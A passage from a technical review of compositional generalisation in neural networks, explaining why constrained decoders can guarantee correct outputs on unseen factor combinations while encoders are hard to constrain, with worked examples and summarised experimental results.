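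They also tested deep networks on pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of small photographs. The networks' answers to new sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and were more accurate when training covered more values, as the theory predicts. On the context task, the networks did worse than chance when training left out the whole group of inputs and better than chance when it left out only part of it. The agreement is qualitative, because the measured factor in convolutional networks did not follow the formula exactly.

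The theory fits learned codes less well. Lippl and Stachenfeld applied it to 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained with six disentanglement methods. On average, readouts from these codes behaved roughly additively and failed on equivalence. But the codes only partly met the theory's assumption about similarity, and the predicted link between *S* and the error on addition did not appear.

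The limits also do not apply to every network. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks solved the equivalence task when they started with very small weights, so that training changed their internal features substantially. Single units came to respond in the same way to all the items in a class.

### Image generators

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide a larger test. A condition encoder turns the request into a code, and the diffusion network acts as the decoder. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained such models on rendered scenes of simple objects. One task pairs ten sphere colours with ten cube colours, and others pair colour with the number of objects or with their relative position. They left out up to eight of the ten diagonals of each 10-by-10 grid of combinations,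 so every individual value still occurred in training.

Accuracy on the unseen pairs fell as the researchers left out more of them. Colour pairs held up best and spatial relations worst. To test whether the condition encoder was responsible, the researchers replaced it with a frozen encoder that they had trained separately to classify the concepts, which gave more disentangled codes. With a U-Net, an older type of diffusion network, this improved accuracy on unseen combinations only marginally. With a newer transformer-based network, the frozen encoder did about as well as the text encoder of CLIP, a large pretrained image-text model, and the gains were more noticeable. Accuracy still fell as more pairs were left out.

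Jeong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion network itself has trouble recombining concepts. Their experiment tests this less cleanly than the bump task, because a classifier's codes need not be perfectly disentangled. The original encoder also processed the two colours separately, which may have left little room for improvement. There is some evidence that better codes help. In a few examples from SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) found that concepts combined more successfully when they were disentangled in the model's internal features, though it describes these examples as only suggestive.

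### Telling a wrong code from a wrongly used one

Suppose an autoencoder receives a yellow heart and draws a red one. The encoder may have put "red" in the colour part of the code, or it may have correctly put "yellow" there and the decoder may have drawn a red heart it had memorised. Both failures give the same image and the same final accuracy, but they need different fixes. Adding stripes to the training data would not fix a wrong code, and a better encoder could not have helped the networks in the bump task, which already had perfect codes.

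Researchers can test the decoder and encoder separately. To test the decoder, they can give it the true code, as Liang and colleagues did. To test the encoder, they can compare each part of its code for the yellow heart with the same part of its codes for familiar images.

The usual linear readout is a less direct test of the encoder, because the readout also learns from incomplete data. Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse a case that matches training a shape readout on red moons, yellow moons and red hearts. The readout's margin on the unseen yellow heart is 2*S*² / (1 − 2*S*²), where the margin is how far the answer lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and equals 1 on the training examples. The margin on the yellow heart is also 1 if the representation has no features for whole pairs (*S* = ½), but it drops to 0.47 at *S* = 0.4. The answer is still correct, but a smaller disturbance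 can make it wrong. A low readout score on new combinations can therefore come partly from the readout, even if the code represents shape in the same way for every colour.

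## When do the seen combinations determine the unseen ones?

In the lamp example, the additive decoder draws two lit lamps correctly if light adds up at the sensors, but not if the sensors saturate. The three training images are the same in both cases, so neither more images of single lamps nor a better network would show which case holds. Whoever builds the model has to assume something about how the lamps combine.

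Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, another version of their paper on slots, turn this into a general condition. Call the true process that turns factors into images the generator, and suppose that an assumption limits it to some class of functions. Training settles the new combinations if any two generators *f*¹ and *f*² in that class satisfy

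*f*¹ = *f*² on every training combination ⟹ *f*¹ = *f*² on every new combination of the same slot values

where "=" allows for reordering the slots and changing the units within each. This property is out-of-domain identifiability. The class of all smooth, invertible generators does not have it. If a class does have it, the correct code of every new image is fixed too, because the correct encoder is the inverse of the generator, although it is much harder to impose the required structure on an encoder.

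Assumptions about how the factors are distributed cannot ensure that the seen combinations determine the unseen ones. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) lists many such assumptions, for example that the factors are independent given some extra variable. These can determine the code for familiar images, but they don't constrain the generator where there is no data. In the extreme case, each value of each slot occurs only once in training. The training combinations then form a one-dimensional curve, and for two balls with two coordinates each, that curve would have to determine the generator's output across a four-dimensional region. This is possible only if the generator itself is restricted. *Concept Modulation Models* gives a similar requirement for models that condition on attributes. If two models agree on the training attributes, they also agree on an unseen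 attribute exactly when the equations that link them on the training attributes still hold for the unseen one.

### A known rule for combining the parts

The most direct assumption is that the combination rule is already known. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, write the generator as

*f*(*z*) = *C*(*φ*₁(*z*₁), …, *φ*ₖ(*z*ₖ))

Each function *φ* turns the values in one slot into an intermediate picture, and *C* combines the pictures. With saturating lamps, *C* adds the light and caps the sum at 1. A model with this rule built in needs to learn only what each lamp does alone to give the correct output, (1, 1, 1), for both lamps together.

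The formula alone does not restrict the generator, because any generator can serve as its own *C*, with *φ* functions that pass the factors through unchanged. The restriction comes from requiring the model to share the true *C*. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model that meets this requirement and fits the training images perfectly is also correct on new combinations, under two main conditions on the training data.

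The first is that every slot takes all the values in training that it will take in the test. The second concerns occlusion. If one object always hides part of another, the training images never show what the hidden part looks like. For each value of slot *k*, there must therefore be a set *P*′ of training combinations that share this value and satisfy

rank Σ ∂*C*/∂*φ*ₖ = *M*

where the sum runs over *P*′ and *M* is the number of values in the intermediate picture, or 12,288 for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The derivative measures how each of those values affects the final image. A hidden pixel has no effect and contributes a column of zeros, so the sum can reach full rank only if every pixel of the object is visible in at least one image of the set. In practice, the object at the back has to appear with the object in front in several different places.

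Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on pictures of two sprites, small flat figures that vary in position, shape, size and colour. The networks received the true factors, so no encoder was involved. In the main training set, one sprite stayed in a base configuration while the other varied freely. An ordinary network and a network with a built-in overlay rule both fitted the seen combinations with an R² of about 0.95.

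| Training combinations | Network | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole grid | Ordinary | 0.931 |
| One sprite in a base configuration | Ordinary | −0.500 |
| One sprite in a base configuration | Built-in rule | 0.951 |
| Same, with a gap in one sprite's positions | Built-in rule | 0.895 |
| Two sprites always nearly alike, with heavy overlap | Built-in rule | 0.589 |
| One sprite in a base configuration | Built-in rule with transparency | 0.979 |

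The ordinary network scored −0.5, which is worse than a network that always draws the average image. When the positions had a gap, the network's errors were concentrated in that gap, as the first condition predicts. The last row breaks the second condition, because the colour of a fully transparent pixel never affects the image, whatever the training data. The network still did better than any other, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

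Wiedemer and colleagues consider the rule approximately known for objects in a scene and instruments in a piece of music, but not for language. Their theorem also covers only a model that receives the true factors. A later theorem, by a team that included some of the same researchers, extends the idea to autoencoders.

### Additive generators

If the rule is a plain sum, training images can reveal more. Lachapelle and colleagues study generators of the form

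*f*(*z*) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + … + *f*ₖ(*z*ₖ)

and prove that an autoencoder with an additive decoder can recover the slots, up to their order and units, from images alone. The same decoder then draws every new combination of slot values correctly, which Lachapelle and colleagues call Cartesian-product extrapolation.

The proof assumes that the autoencoder reproduces the training images exactly and that the training combinations form one connected region. Without a connected region, the first slot might represent the red ball in one part of the data and the green ball in another. The generator must also be sufficiently nonlinear, meaning that its first and second derivatives within the slots are linearly independent. Two balls with two coordinates each give ten such derivatives, so an image must have at least ten pixel values.

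A linear generator fails this last condition. If the image is a matrix times the factors, a decoder can undo any invertible mixture of the factors, so the mixed code fits as well as the true one. The images of the two lamps are linear, so the earlier argument about the additive decoder worked only because the lamps' states were given.

Lachapelle and colleagues trained models on images of two balls that were never both high up, then scored how well each part of the code tracked its matching ball, with 100 as a perfect score. The average over ten runs was 91.5 with an additive decoder and 70.6 with an ordinary one. On the unseen images alone, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7. Both decoders reproduced the training images with very small errors, so low reconstruction error did not indicate which code was better.

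Additive generators cannot describe occlusion. If training shows a red ball and a green ball only apart, an additive decoder draws a yellow patch where the red ball covers the green one, because it adds red light to green light. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore removed images with occlusion from their two-dimensional dataset. Many models that separate objects use masks, which assign each pixel mostly to one object. These models can represent occlusion, but they are not additive, because each object's mask depends on all the other objects.

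An additive decoder has a different problem with properties of the same object. Suppose that shape and colour are separate slots, and that training shows a red moon, a yellow moon and a red heart, all of the same size and in the same place. An additive decoder can fit these three pictures, and its yellow heart is then

red heart + yellow moon − red moon

The two moons cancel in the red channel and leave a heart. Only the yellow moon has any green, so the result is a red heart with a green moon on top. An additive decoder of this kind could not even fit the training pictures on the earlier grid, which had six seen pairings.

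Colour and shape combine more like a product than a sum, because the colour sets how bright the pixels inside the shape are. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results also cover sums passed through a known invertible function, and taking logarithms turns products into sums. But a black pixel has the value zero, which has no logarithm, so this does not work for pictures on a black background.

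Putting shape and colour in the same slot makes the decoder additive again, but the yellow heart is then a new value of that slot, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a trade-off in which dividing the code more finely gives a stronger guarantee for fewer kinds of images.

### Generators with limited interaction

*Interaction Asymmetry* relaxes additivity by allowing slots to affect each other up to a fixed order *n*. The order determines which derivatives must be zero when *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* belong to different slots.

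| Order | Condition at every pixel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∂*f*/∂*zᵢ* · ∂*f*/∂*zⱼ* = 0, so at most one slot affects the pixel at a time | Objects that never overlap |
| 1 | ∂²*f*/∂*zᵢ*∂*zⱼ* = 0, so the slots add up | Light from two lamps |
| 2 | All third derivatives that involve both slots are zero | A lamp's strength times a surface's reflectance |

Generators of order *n* have the form

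*f*(*z*) = Σ *f*ₖ(*z*ₖ) + Σ *c*_α *z*^α

The first sum has one arbitrary function for each slot. The second is a polynomial of degree at most *n* that can multiply factors from different slots. Each coefficient *c*_α is a fixed picture. For orders 0 and 1, the second sum disappears.

The new combinations are determined because a polynomial that is known on a short interval is known everywhere. Suppose the two lamps have dimmers. Training shows each lamp alone at every brightness from 0 to 1, but both together only up to 0.2. If the generator is *a*(*z*₁) + *b*(*z*₂) + *cz*₁*z*₂, then

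*f*(0.2, 0.2) − *f*(0.2, 0) − *f*(0, 0.2) + *f*(0, 0) = 0.04*c*

which gives *c*. The image of two fully lit lamps is then *f*(1, 0) + *f*(0, 1) − *f*(0, 0) + *c*.

This example also shows how fragile the result is in practice. An error of 0.01 in the left-hand side becomes an error of 0.25 in the prediction because it is divided by 0.04. The result also depends on the assumed order of interaction. An extra term *z*₁²*z*₂² adds only 0.0016 when both lamps are at 0.2, which a network could easily fail to fit, but it adds 1 when both are fully lit. The theorem avoids both problems by assuming that the model matches the training images exactly and that both it and the generator satisfy the limit on interactions everywhere.

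Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the result for orders up to 2 and conjecture that it holds for higher ones. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues later state it for any order and describe the class as the largest for which anyone has shown out-of-domain identifiability.

The paper is named after a second assumption, that parts of the same concept interact in a more complex way than parts of different concepts. This helps to decide what counts as a slot. A car can move without changing the street around it, but moving only its front half leaves something that is no longer a car. If the car's two halves interact at order *n* + 1, a model whose slots interact only up to order *n* cannot split the car between two slots. Under some further conditions, such a model recovers the slots from images, as in the additive case.

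To test this, the team trained a Transformer decoder with a penalty that discourages pixels from depending on several slots. They did not build the polynomial into the decoder because its true order is usually unknown and the formula might be too restrictive. On scenes of simple 3D objects with shadows and reflections, they measured how much each pixel depended on a single slot, with 100% meaning complete dependence. The score was 54.8% without any penalties and 83.8% with this penalty and the usual VAE penalty. A more rigid decoder, which draws each slot separately, scored 95.3% but could not draw the reflections. The team tested how well the model separated objects in familiar scenes, but did not test new combinations.

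Occlusion still does not fit the formula exactly. If *m*(*z*₁) is 1 where the front object covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere, the pixel shows

*m*(*z*₁) · front + (1 − *m*(*z*₁)) · back(*z*₂)

Here *m* multiplies a function of the other slot, and neither is normally a polynomial in the objects' positions. A polynomial can therefore only approximate occlusion, and the approximation may be good within the training range but bad outside it. The same applies when colour and shape are separate slots, because the outline of a heart is not a polynomial in its size. Of the three approaches, only the known combination rule can describe occlusion exactly, provided that the hidden parts are visible elsewhere in the training data.

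### A condition on the structure of the network

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, a revised version of the paper with the three-bit experiment, puts the assumption in the network's wiring. A component is any function that takes a few inputs and returns one output, and a computation graph shows how components feed into each other. A reference graph gives the right answer for every example, and in the test its components receive only inputs that they already received in training. Li says that a model generalises if correct answers in training guarantee correct answers in the test. The theorem, which Li checked with the proof assistant Lean 4, is that a model provably generalises if and only if, for some reference graph:

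- the model's graph has the same structure
- the model's internal values are unambiguous, so that no value in training stands for two different values in the reference graph
- the internal values are minimal, so that there are no more of them in training than in the reference graph

The last two conditions together make the model's internal values match the reference values one to one. The proof that the conditions are enough follows a test example through the graph from the inputs up. The first components receive inputs that occurred in training, so they return values that occurred in training. The next components therefore also receive inputs that occurred in training, and so on up to the final answer, which must equal a correct answer from training.

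In the three-bit task, the reference graph is the two-step structure described earlier, and the training strings are 000, 010, 101, 111, 001 and 011. The revised paper reports the average accuracy over 25 runs. Every version of the model had perfect training accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on 100 and 110 |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1.0 |
| One network reads all three bits together | 0.0 |
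| Training leaves out 001 and 011 | 0.0 |
| No noise or size penalty on the internal values | 0.0 |

The third row is about the data. With only 000, 010, 101 and 111 in training, the answer always equals the second bit. The first component can therefore pass on the second bit and ignore the first, which gives 00 and 10 the same internal value. Adding 001 and 011 to training prevents this, because 101 and 001 would both reach the second component as (0, 1), but the answer is 0 for 101 and 1 for 001.

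The noise and penalty in the last row resemble those in Li's 2021 design and force the values to be minimal. With noise of variance α, a value of average power *P* can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + *P*/α) bits, and the penalty pushes *P* down.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about Transformers on synthetic tasks, arguing that they can generalise to a new combination only if it is covered, meaning that it can be reached from training examples by swapping functionally equivalent fragments. Two fragments are functionally equivalent if they give identical results in every context they share in the training data. In the three-bit task, 00 and 11 give the same answer before a 1, so swapping them in 000 gives 110. Similarly, 01 and 10 are equivalent, so 010 gives 100. If 001 and 011 are also missing, 10 shares no context with 00 or 01, so the data do not determine which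 of them it should behave like. Coverage alone is not enough, since the network that read all three bits together still failed on both covered strings.

### Must every component receive familiar inputs?

The "only if" half of Li's theorem assumes that a model provably generalises only if its components receive familiar inputs, "or an equivalent condition holds". Given this assumption and correct answers in training, a model that generalises itself meets the definition of a reference graph, because its structure and values match themselves. The theorem therefore does not require a model to copy the structure that people see in a task. Several structures may work, and Li notes that the three-bit task can be decomposed in other ways.

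Li defends the assumption mainly by pointing to the plain and gated encoders, which fit the training examples equally well. Requiring familiar inputs to every component is one way to rule out the wrong model. Li also expects networks to treat new inputs as familiar ones, and adds that once a layer maps two inputs to the same value, later layers cannot separate them.

A component needs either familiar inputs or a known form that fixes its output on unfamiliar ones, and the phrase "or an equivalent condition" must include the second case. In the additive decoder, each branch receives a familiar value, but the final sum receives a pair of pictures that never occurred together. The sum is still correct because its form is fixed in advance. The linear encoder in the lamp example also handles an image that it never received. An alternative version of the theorem drops the assumption by making familiar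 component inputs part of the definition of generalisation, under which models like these two do not generalise.

A general-purpose encoder that takes a whole image as one component has neither, because the full list of pixel values for a yellow heart never occurred in training. This is an inference from Li's assumption, and the paper does not work through the case of images.

One could count the encoder's layers as separate components. The early layers read small patches, and many patches of a yellow heart look much like patches of a yellow moon. The later layers have to combine these patches into a shape and a colour, and their inputs are familiar only if the early layers have already removed whatever is new about the combination. Training without yellow hearts does not ensure this, though it may happen anyway.

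## Why is the right structure harder to build into an encoder than into a decoder?

An additive decoder can draw a combination that it never produced in training because its final step is always a sum. One could try to fix the encoder's form in the same way. If the generator belongs to a known class, such as the additive functions, then the correct encoder belongs to the class of their inverses, and an encoder restricted to exactly that class would generalise. Brady and colleagues accept this, but their theorems suggest that in general nobody can impose the restriction in practice without the help of a decoder.

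### What it takes to constrain a decoder

An additive generator with two factors meets the order-1 condition from the earlier table at every pixel *k*:

∂²*f*ₖ/∂*z*₁∂*z*₂ = 0

The condition has the same form for every image because *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the decoder's inputs. The codes at which it must hold are also known before anyone has seen the pictures, because each new combination pairs slot values that occurred in training. To check a decoder at the yellow heart, one combines the values for "heart" and "yellow" seen in training and measures the derivative there.

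An architecture with one branch per slot and a final sum satisfies the condition automatically. The penalty on the Transformer decoder described earlier is looser but more flexible. Each pixel divides its attention among the slots, and the penalty sums the products of the attention weights for every pair of slots. A pixel that attends to one slot adds nothing to the penalty, a 0.9 to 0.1 split adds 0.09, and an even split between two slots adds 0.25. The penalty only pushes the decoder towards the right class, and Brady and colleagues say that enforcing the exact form does not scale.

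### The matching condition for the inverse

Suppose first that an image has exactly as many pixel values as there are factors. The correct encoder *g* undoes the generator, so *g*(*f*(*z*)) = *z*. Differentiating output *s* of the encoder with respect to *z*ⱼ gives

Σₖ (∂*g*ₛ/∂*x*ₖ)(∂*f*ₖ/∂*z*ⱼ) = 1 if *s* = *j*, and 0 otherwise

The right-hand side is constant, so differentiating again, this time with respect to *z*ᵢ, gives zero:

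Σₖₗ (∂²*g*ₛ/∂*x*ₖ∂*x*ₗ)(∂*f*ₖ/∂*z*ⱼ)(∂*f*ₗ/∂*z*ᵢ) + Σₖ (∂*g*ₛ/∂*x*ₖ)(∂²*f*ₖ/∂*z*ᵢ∂*z*ⱼ) = 0

Write *Df* for the matrix of first derivatives of *f*, and *D*²*f*ₖ for the matrix of second derivatives at pixel *k*. The equation becomes

(*Df*)ᵀ *D*²*g*ₛ *Df* + Σₖ (∂*g*ₛ/∂*x*ₖ) *D*²*f*ₖ = 0

If the generator is additive, every *D*²*f*ₖ is diagonal, because its off-diagonal entries are the cross-factor derivatives. The second term is then diagonal, so the first must be too. With equal numbers of pixels and factors, *Df* is simply the inverse of *Dg*, which leaves a condition on the encoder alone:

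(*Dg*)⁻ᵀ *D*²*g*ₛ (*Dg*)⁻¹ is diagonal for every *s*

Brady and colleagues also prove the converse. A smooth, invertible encoder that satisfies this condition everywhere is the inverse of some additive generator.

A two-pixel example shows how this differs from the decoder's condition. Measure brightness relative to mid-grey, so that negative values make sense, and let the generator be

*x* = (*z*₁² + *z*₁, −*z*₁²) + (−*z*₂, *z*₂)

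The decoder *x*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₁² − *z*₂, *x*₂ = *z*₂ − *z*₁² is additive, because each pixel is a function of *z*₁ plus a function of *z*₂. Its inverse, the encoder *g*, is *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *z*₂ = *x*₂ + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)². The second output contains the product 2*x*₁*x*₂, so a rule that banned mixed derivatives between pixels, as the decoder's rule bans them between factors, would exclude this correct encoder. The right rule is that the encoder's mixed derivative must be zero along the directions in which the picture moves when one factor changes, which are the columns of (*Dg*)⁻¹. Here those directions are (1 + 2*z*₁, −2*z*₁) for the first factor and (−1, 1) for the second, and the mixed derivative along them is zero. But the first direction changes with *z*₁, from (1, 0) at *z*₁ = 0 to (3, −2) at *z*₁ = 1. A penalty on the encoder would therefore have to compute the directions for each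 image from the encoder's own derivatives.

### More pixels than factors

Even this condition disappears for real images, which have far more pixel values than factors. *Dg* no longer determines *Df*, because many different matrices *Df* satisfy *Dg* · *Df* = identity. Theorem 3.2 of Brady and colleagues assumes *d*ₓ ≥ *d*_z³, where *d*ₓ is the number of pixel values and *d*_z the number of factors. It states that for any point in image space, any symmetric matrices chosen as the encoder's second derivatives there, and almost any matrix chosen as its first derivatives, some generator in the allowed class produces that image and has an inverse with exactly those derivatives. So checking an encoder's first and second derivatives at a point cannot rule it out, apart from a negligible set of exceptions.

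The proof builds a suitable generator at the chosen point. This requires one direction in image space for each factor, and the encoder's mixed derivatives must be zero for every pair of directions. Each direction already chosen adds *d*_z² linear equations that the next one must satisfy. With at least *d*_z³ pixel values, there are always enough dimensions to solve them. The generator's second derivatives can then cancel the remaining diagonal terms, and standard techniques extend the construction beyond that point.

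A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels meets the threshold for up to 23 factors, which is enough for a simple scene. Brady and colleagues compare the number of unknowns with the number of equations and expect the result to hold from about *d*_z(*d*_z + 1)/2 pixel values, which would allow 156 factors for the same image. The difference between the proven and estimated thresholds matters for their own experiments, where images have 150,528 values and codes have 192 numbers. If all 192 count as factors, the images fall short of the proven threshold of about seven million but easily pass the estimated one of 18,528.

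The lamps give a small illustration. Consider the encoder

*h*(*x*) = [½*x*₁(1 − *x*₃) + ½(*x*₂ − *x*₃), *x*₃]

and two additive set-ups. In set-up A, lamp 1 lights the left and middle sensors, as before. In set-up B, it lights only the middle sensor, twice as brightly. Lamp 2 is the same in both.

| Lamps | Image in A | Code in A | Image in B | Code in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), seen | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
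| (1, 0), seen | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), seen | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), unseen | (1, 2, 1) | (½, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 1) |

The same encoder is wrong on the held-out image in A but right in B, where the faulty product *x*₁(1 − *x*₃) does no harm because the left sensor is always dark. It would still be right in B if the lamps had dimmers. Whether the encoder generalises depends on which images can occur, so nobody could tell from its formula alone.

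The requirement on the encoder holds only along the data manifold, where the matrix (*Df*)ᵀ *D*²*g*ₛ *Df* must be diagonal. The columns of *Df* are the directions in which real images can change. In A, these are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the mixed derivative of the encoder's first output along them is −½, which violates the condition and reveals the fault. In B, the directions are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the mixed derivative is 0, which satisfies the condition for that output.

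Applying this condition requires knowing the directions. One can estimate them from the data near the training images, but there are no images near a yellow heart to estimate them from, and the surface may curve between the training images and the heart. Brady and colleagues conclude that any such penalty depends on the data and implicitly assumes knowledge of the out-of-domain images.

If the generator is additive, the direction for lamp 1 does not depend on lamp 2, so one could work out the missing directions from the training images. But that calculation is effectively a decoder. Replay uses the same fact more directly, by training the encoder on images that a decoder makes from recombined codes.

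### Can an architecture rule out the wrong encoders?

An engineer might instead look for an encoder architecture that can represent only correct encoders, just as a decoder that sums the outputs of separate branches can represent only additive functions. Brady and colleagues prove an obstacle to this, again assuming equal numbers of pixels and factors. If a family of encoders contains the inverse of every additive generator and the sum of any two of its members, it can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well, so choosing that family does not restrict the encoder.

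The proof adds inverses of additive generators to get functions that are not inverses. The additive generators (*z*₁ + *z*₂², *z*₂) and (−*z*₁ − *z*₂², −*z*₂) have the inverses (*x*₁ − *x*₂², *x*₂) and (−*x*₁ − *x*₂², −*x*₂), respectively. These inverses sum to (−2*x*₂², 0), which ignores the first pixel and encodes no factor in its second part. Similar sums produce all the other powers, and then products of pixels, through identities such as (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² = 4*x*₁*x*₂. This gives all polynomials, including the gated lamp encoder, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function. In contrast, the sum of two additive decoders is still additive.

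The assumption about sums holds for linear and kernel models, for a trained readout on fixed features, and for infinitely wide networks. It does not generally hold for a network of fixed size, so the theorem does not strictly cover the networks people train. Brady and colleagues respond that a network usually has to be wide to be expressive enough. For images with more pixels than factors, they prove a weaker version of the theorem. It also requires that the family stay closed when some pixels are blanked out, and that some small group of pixels determine all the factors. Under those conditions, the family can assign essentially any code to the images.

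### When each pixel shows only one object

An encoder can have some of the decoder's structure if each pixel depends on at most one slot, as in scenes whose objects never overlap. A generator with this property has an inverse in which no pixel influences more than one slot. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call such a generator compositional in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*.

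This condition constrains the encoder in terms of fixed pixel axes, without reference to the manifold. It would exclude the gated lamp encoder, because the right sensor influences the codes of both lamps. If the lamps did not overlap, so that lamp 1 lit only the left sensor and lamp 2 only the right one, the plain encoder [*x*₁, *x*₃] would satisfy it.

Objects move from picture to picture, so the assignment of pixels to slots changes with the scene. A pixel in the top left corner may belong to a moon in one picture and to a heart in the next. According to the 2025 paper, the condition is still hard to use because nobody knows this assignment in advance. The encoder has to work it out for each image, including images of new combinations. This is still easier than following an unknown surface, which fits the earlier results on pairs of animals that never overlap.

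The 2023 team also constrained the decoder rather than the encoder. Their theorem covers any smooth, invertible encoder whose inverse is compositional. Such an encoder recovers the true slots up to order and units, even if the objects' properties depend on each other. The theorem also requires each slot to hold a single object, defined by the rank of the derivative matrix, which counts how many independent ways a group of pixels can change. If two separate balls have two coordinates each, the pixels of each ball have rank 2 and the pixels of both together have rank 4, so the balls count as two objects. The two halves of one ball also have rank 2 each, but they have rank 2 together because both depend on the same two coordinates.

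The proof then relies on the slots' limited capacity. An encoder that packs two whole objects into one slot leaves too little room to describe the rest of the scene. If it spreads an object over two slots to save room, some pixel depends on both slots, which the condition forbids. The theorem assumes that every combination of slot values has nonzero probability in training, so by itself it guarantees nothing about missing combinations.

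### How far the result reaches

Brady and colleagues' theorems concern what one can impose explicitly, by design or by a penalty. They do not show that a particular encoder will fail, and a linear encoder handled the unseen pair of lamps without any help. Nor do Brady and colleagues claim that decoders must do better in practice. Theorem 3.2 is also local, covering only first and second derivatives at one point. It leaves open whether training has some preference, acting on the whole function, that favours good encoders.

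Brady and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining may start an encoder in a region where every solution that training can reach also generalises. They could not test this systematically because the pretrained encoders available to them differed in architecture, objective and data all at once.

The wording of the claim has changed between versions of the paper. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026, says that enforcing the right biases on encoders is "generally infeasible using regularization or architectural constraints". A revised abstract, which fits the theorems better, says that the biases are generally infeasible to impose "explicitly" and that a decoder "may" make generalisation substantially easier.

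Networks with a built-in exact inverse, which provide both an encoder and a decoder, don't easily avoid this problem because they generally need images to fill all of pixel space, and real images occupy a thin surface in it.

The theorems also assume a smooth, invertible generator with limited interaction between slots. Strong occlusion breaks invertibility because the image contains no information about the hidden object, and complex shadows or reflections may violate the limit on interaction. Guarantees also exist under other assumptions. Uselis and colleagues list several model classes with proven conditions for compositional generalisation, including constrained decoders with inversion, certain diffusion models, certain classifiers and representations that are sums of one vector per concept.

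The classifiers are the most direct challenge, because they read images without any decoder. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that the probability of an image *x*, given its attributes *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, has the form

*p*(*x* | *z*) = exp(−Σᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*, *z*ᵢ)) / *Z*(*z*)

Each attribute contributes one term to the logarithm, and *Z* is a constant for each combination. Their running example is a set of bird photographs. Training includes waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. Up to a constant, the missing log-probability is then

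log *p*(*x* | waterbird, land) = log *p*(*x* | landbird, land) − log *p*(*x* | landbird, water) + log *p*(*x* | waterbird, water)

The same arithmetic on pixels produced the red heart with a green moon on top. On log-probabilities it only combines scores, so this problem doesn't arise. Mahajan and colleagues train a classifier whose scores are sums of one term per attribute, then adjust the constants for the missing groups. They prove that this works for every combination reachable by such sums and that no others can be recovered.

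Their theorem does not contradict the one about encoders, because it assumes that every attribute combination gives some probability to every possible image. A waterbird on land, for example, would sometimes have to appear with the label "landbird on water", however rarely. No test image would then lie outside the support of the training distribution, and unlimited data would determine the classifier's output for every image. The nine separate sheets of moons, hearts and stars violate this assumption completely. A finite set of photographs would probably contain no examples that rare, so the classifier would still depend on its architecture to fill the gap. The classifier also needs labels for all the attributes during training, which the autoencoders do not.

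Evidence from a very different setting suggests that the decoder can be the weak part. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a language model's internal activity into concepts. The generator is just a matrix times a list of concepts, but there are more concepts than dimensions, so recovery relies on only a few being active at once. Even a linear generator like this can have a complicated inverse. The paper estimates that reading 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one.

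In one set of experiments, the fixed encoder of a sparse autoencoder failed on new combinations of concepts. Computing each input's code by a separate optimisation did not solve the problem, because the columns of the learned decoder matrix pointed in substantially wrong directions. With the true matrix, the same optimisation was nearly perfect. A decoder of the right form is easy to write down, but training still has to find the right matrix, and this became harder as the number of concepts grew.

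### Predicting effects from causes

Brady and colleagues present their theory as a formal justification for the cause-to-effect conjecture by Kilbertus and colleagues. The idea behind the conjecture is older. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues point out that many standard tasks predict causes from their effects. A digit classifier, for example, predicts which digit someone intended to write from the image that the intention caused.

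The argument assumes that the mechanism turning causes into effects carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If the causes become more or less common, the mechanism stays the same, but the best guess of the cause from the effect changes. Suppose the cause *Y* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effect is *X* = *Y* + noise, with the noise spread evenly between −¼ and ¼. The best guess for *X* given *Y* is *Y*. An observed *X* of 1 means that *Y* lies between 0.75 and 1, so the best guess for *Y* is 0.875. If *Y* is instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best guess for *X* is still *Y*, but the best guess for *Y* at *X* = 1 moves to 1.

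Schölkopf and colleagues predicted from this that extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model that predicts effects, but may help one that predicts causes. Their re-analysis of results from three earlier studies supported the prediction. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) restates the broader claim in terms of transfer between datasets. Schölkopf and colleagues also noted that, with finite data, training may favour simple functions that fit well only where the inputs are common, so even a forward model, such as a decoder, may need adapting when the inputs shift.

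The encoder theorems reach a similar conclusion without involving noise. Each image has one correct code regardless of how common it is, so the difficulty comes from the geometry of the images rather than the frequency of the causes. The asymmetry is also partly an assumption. Brady and colleagues start with a generator that is simple in the forward direction, then show that its inverse need not be. With equal numbers of pixels and factors, the same algebra works with the roles swapped, so if the encoder were additive, the awkward condition would fall on the decoder. The case for constraining decoders therefore depends on whether images are simpler to compose from factors than to take apart. Li's comparison between writing a 3D game and building computer vision suggests that they are, as does the large excess of pixels over factors, but neither proves it for every kind of data.

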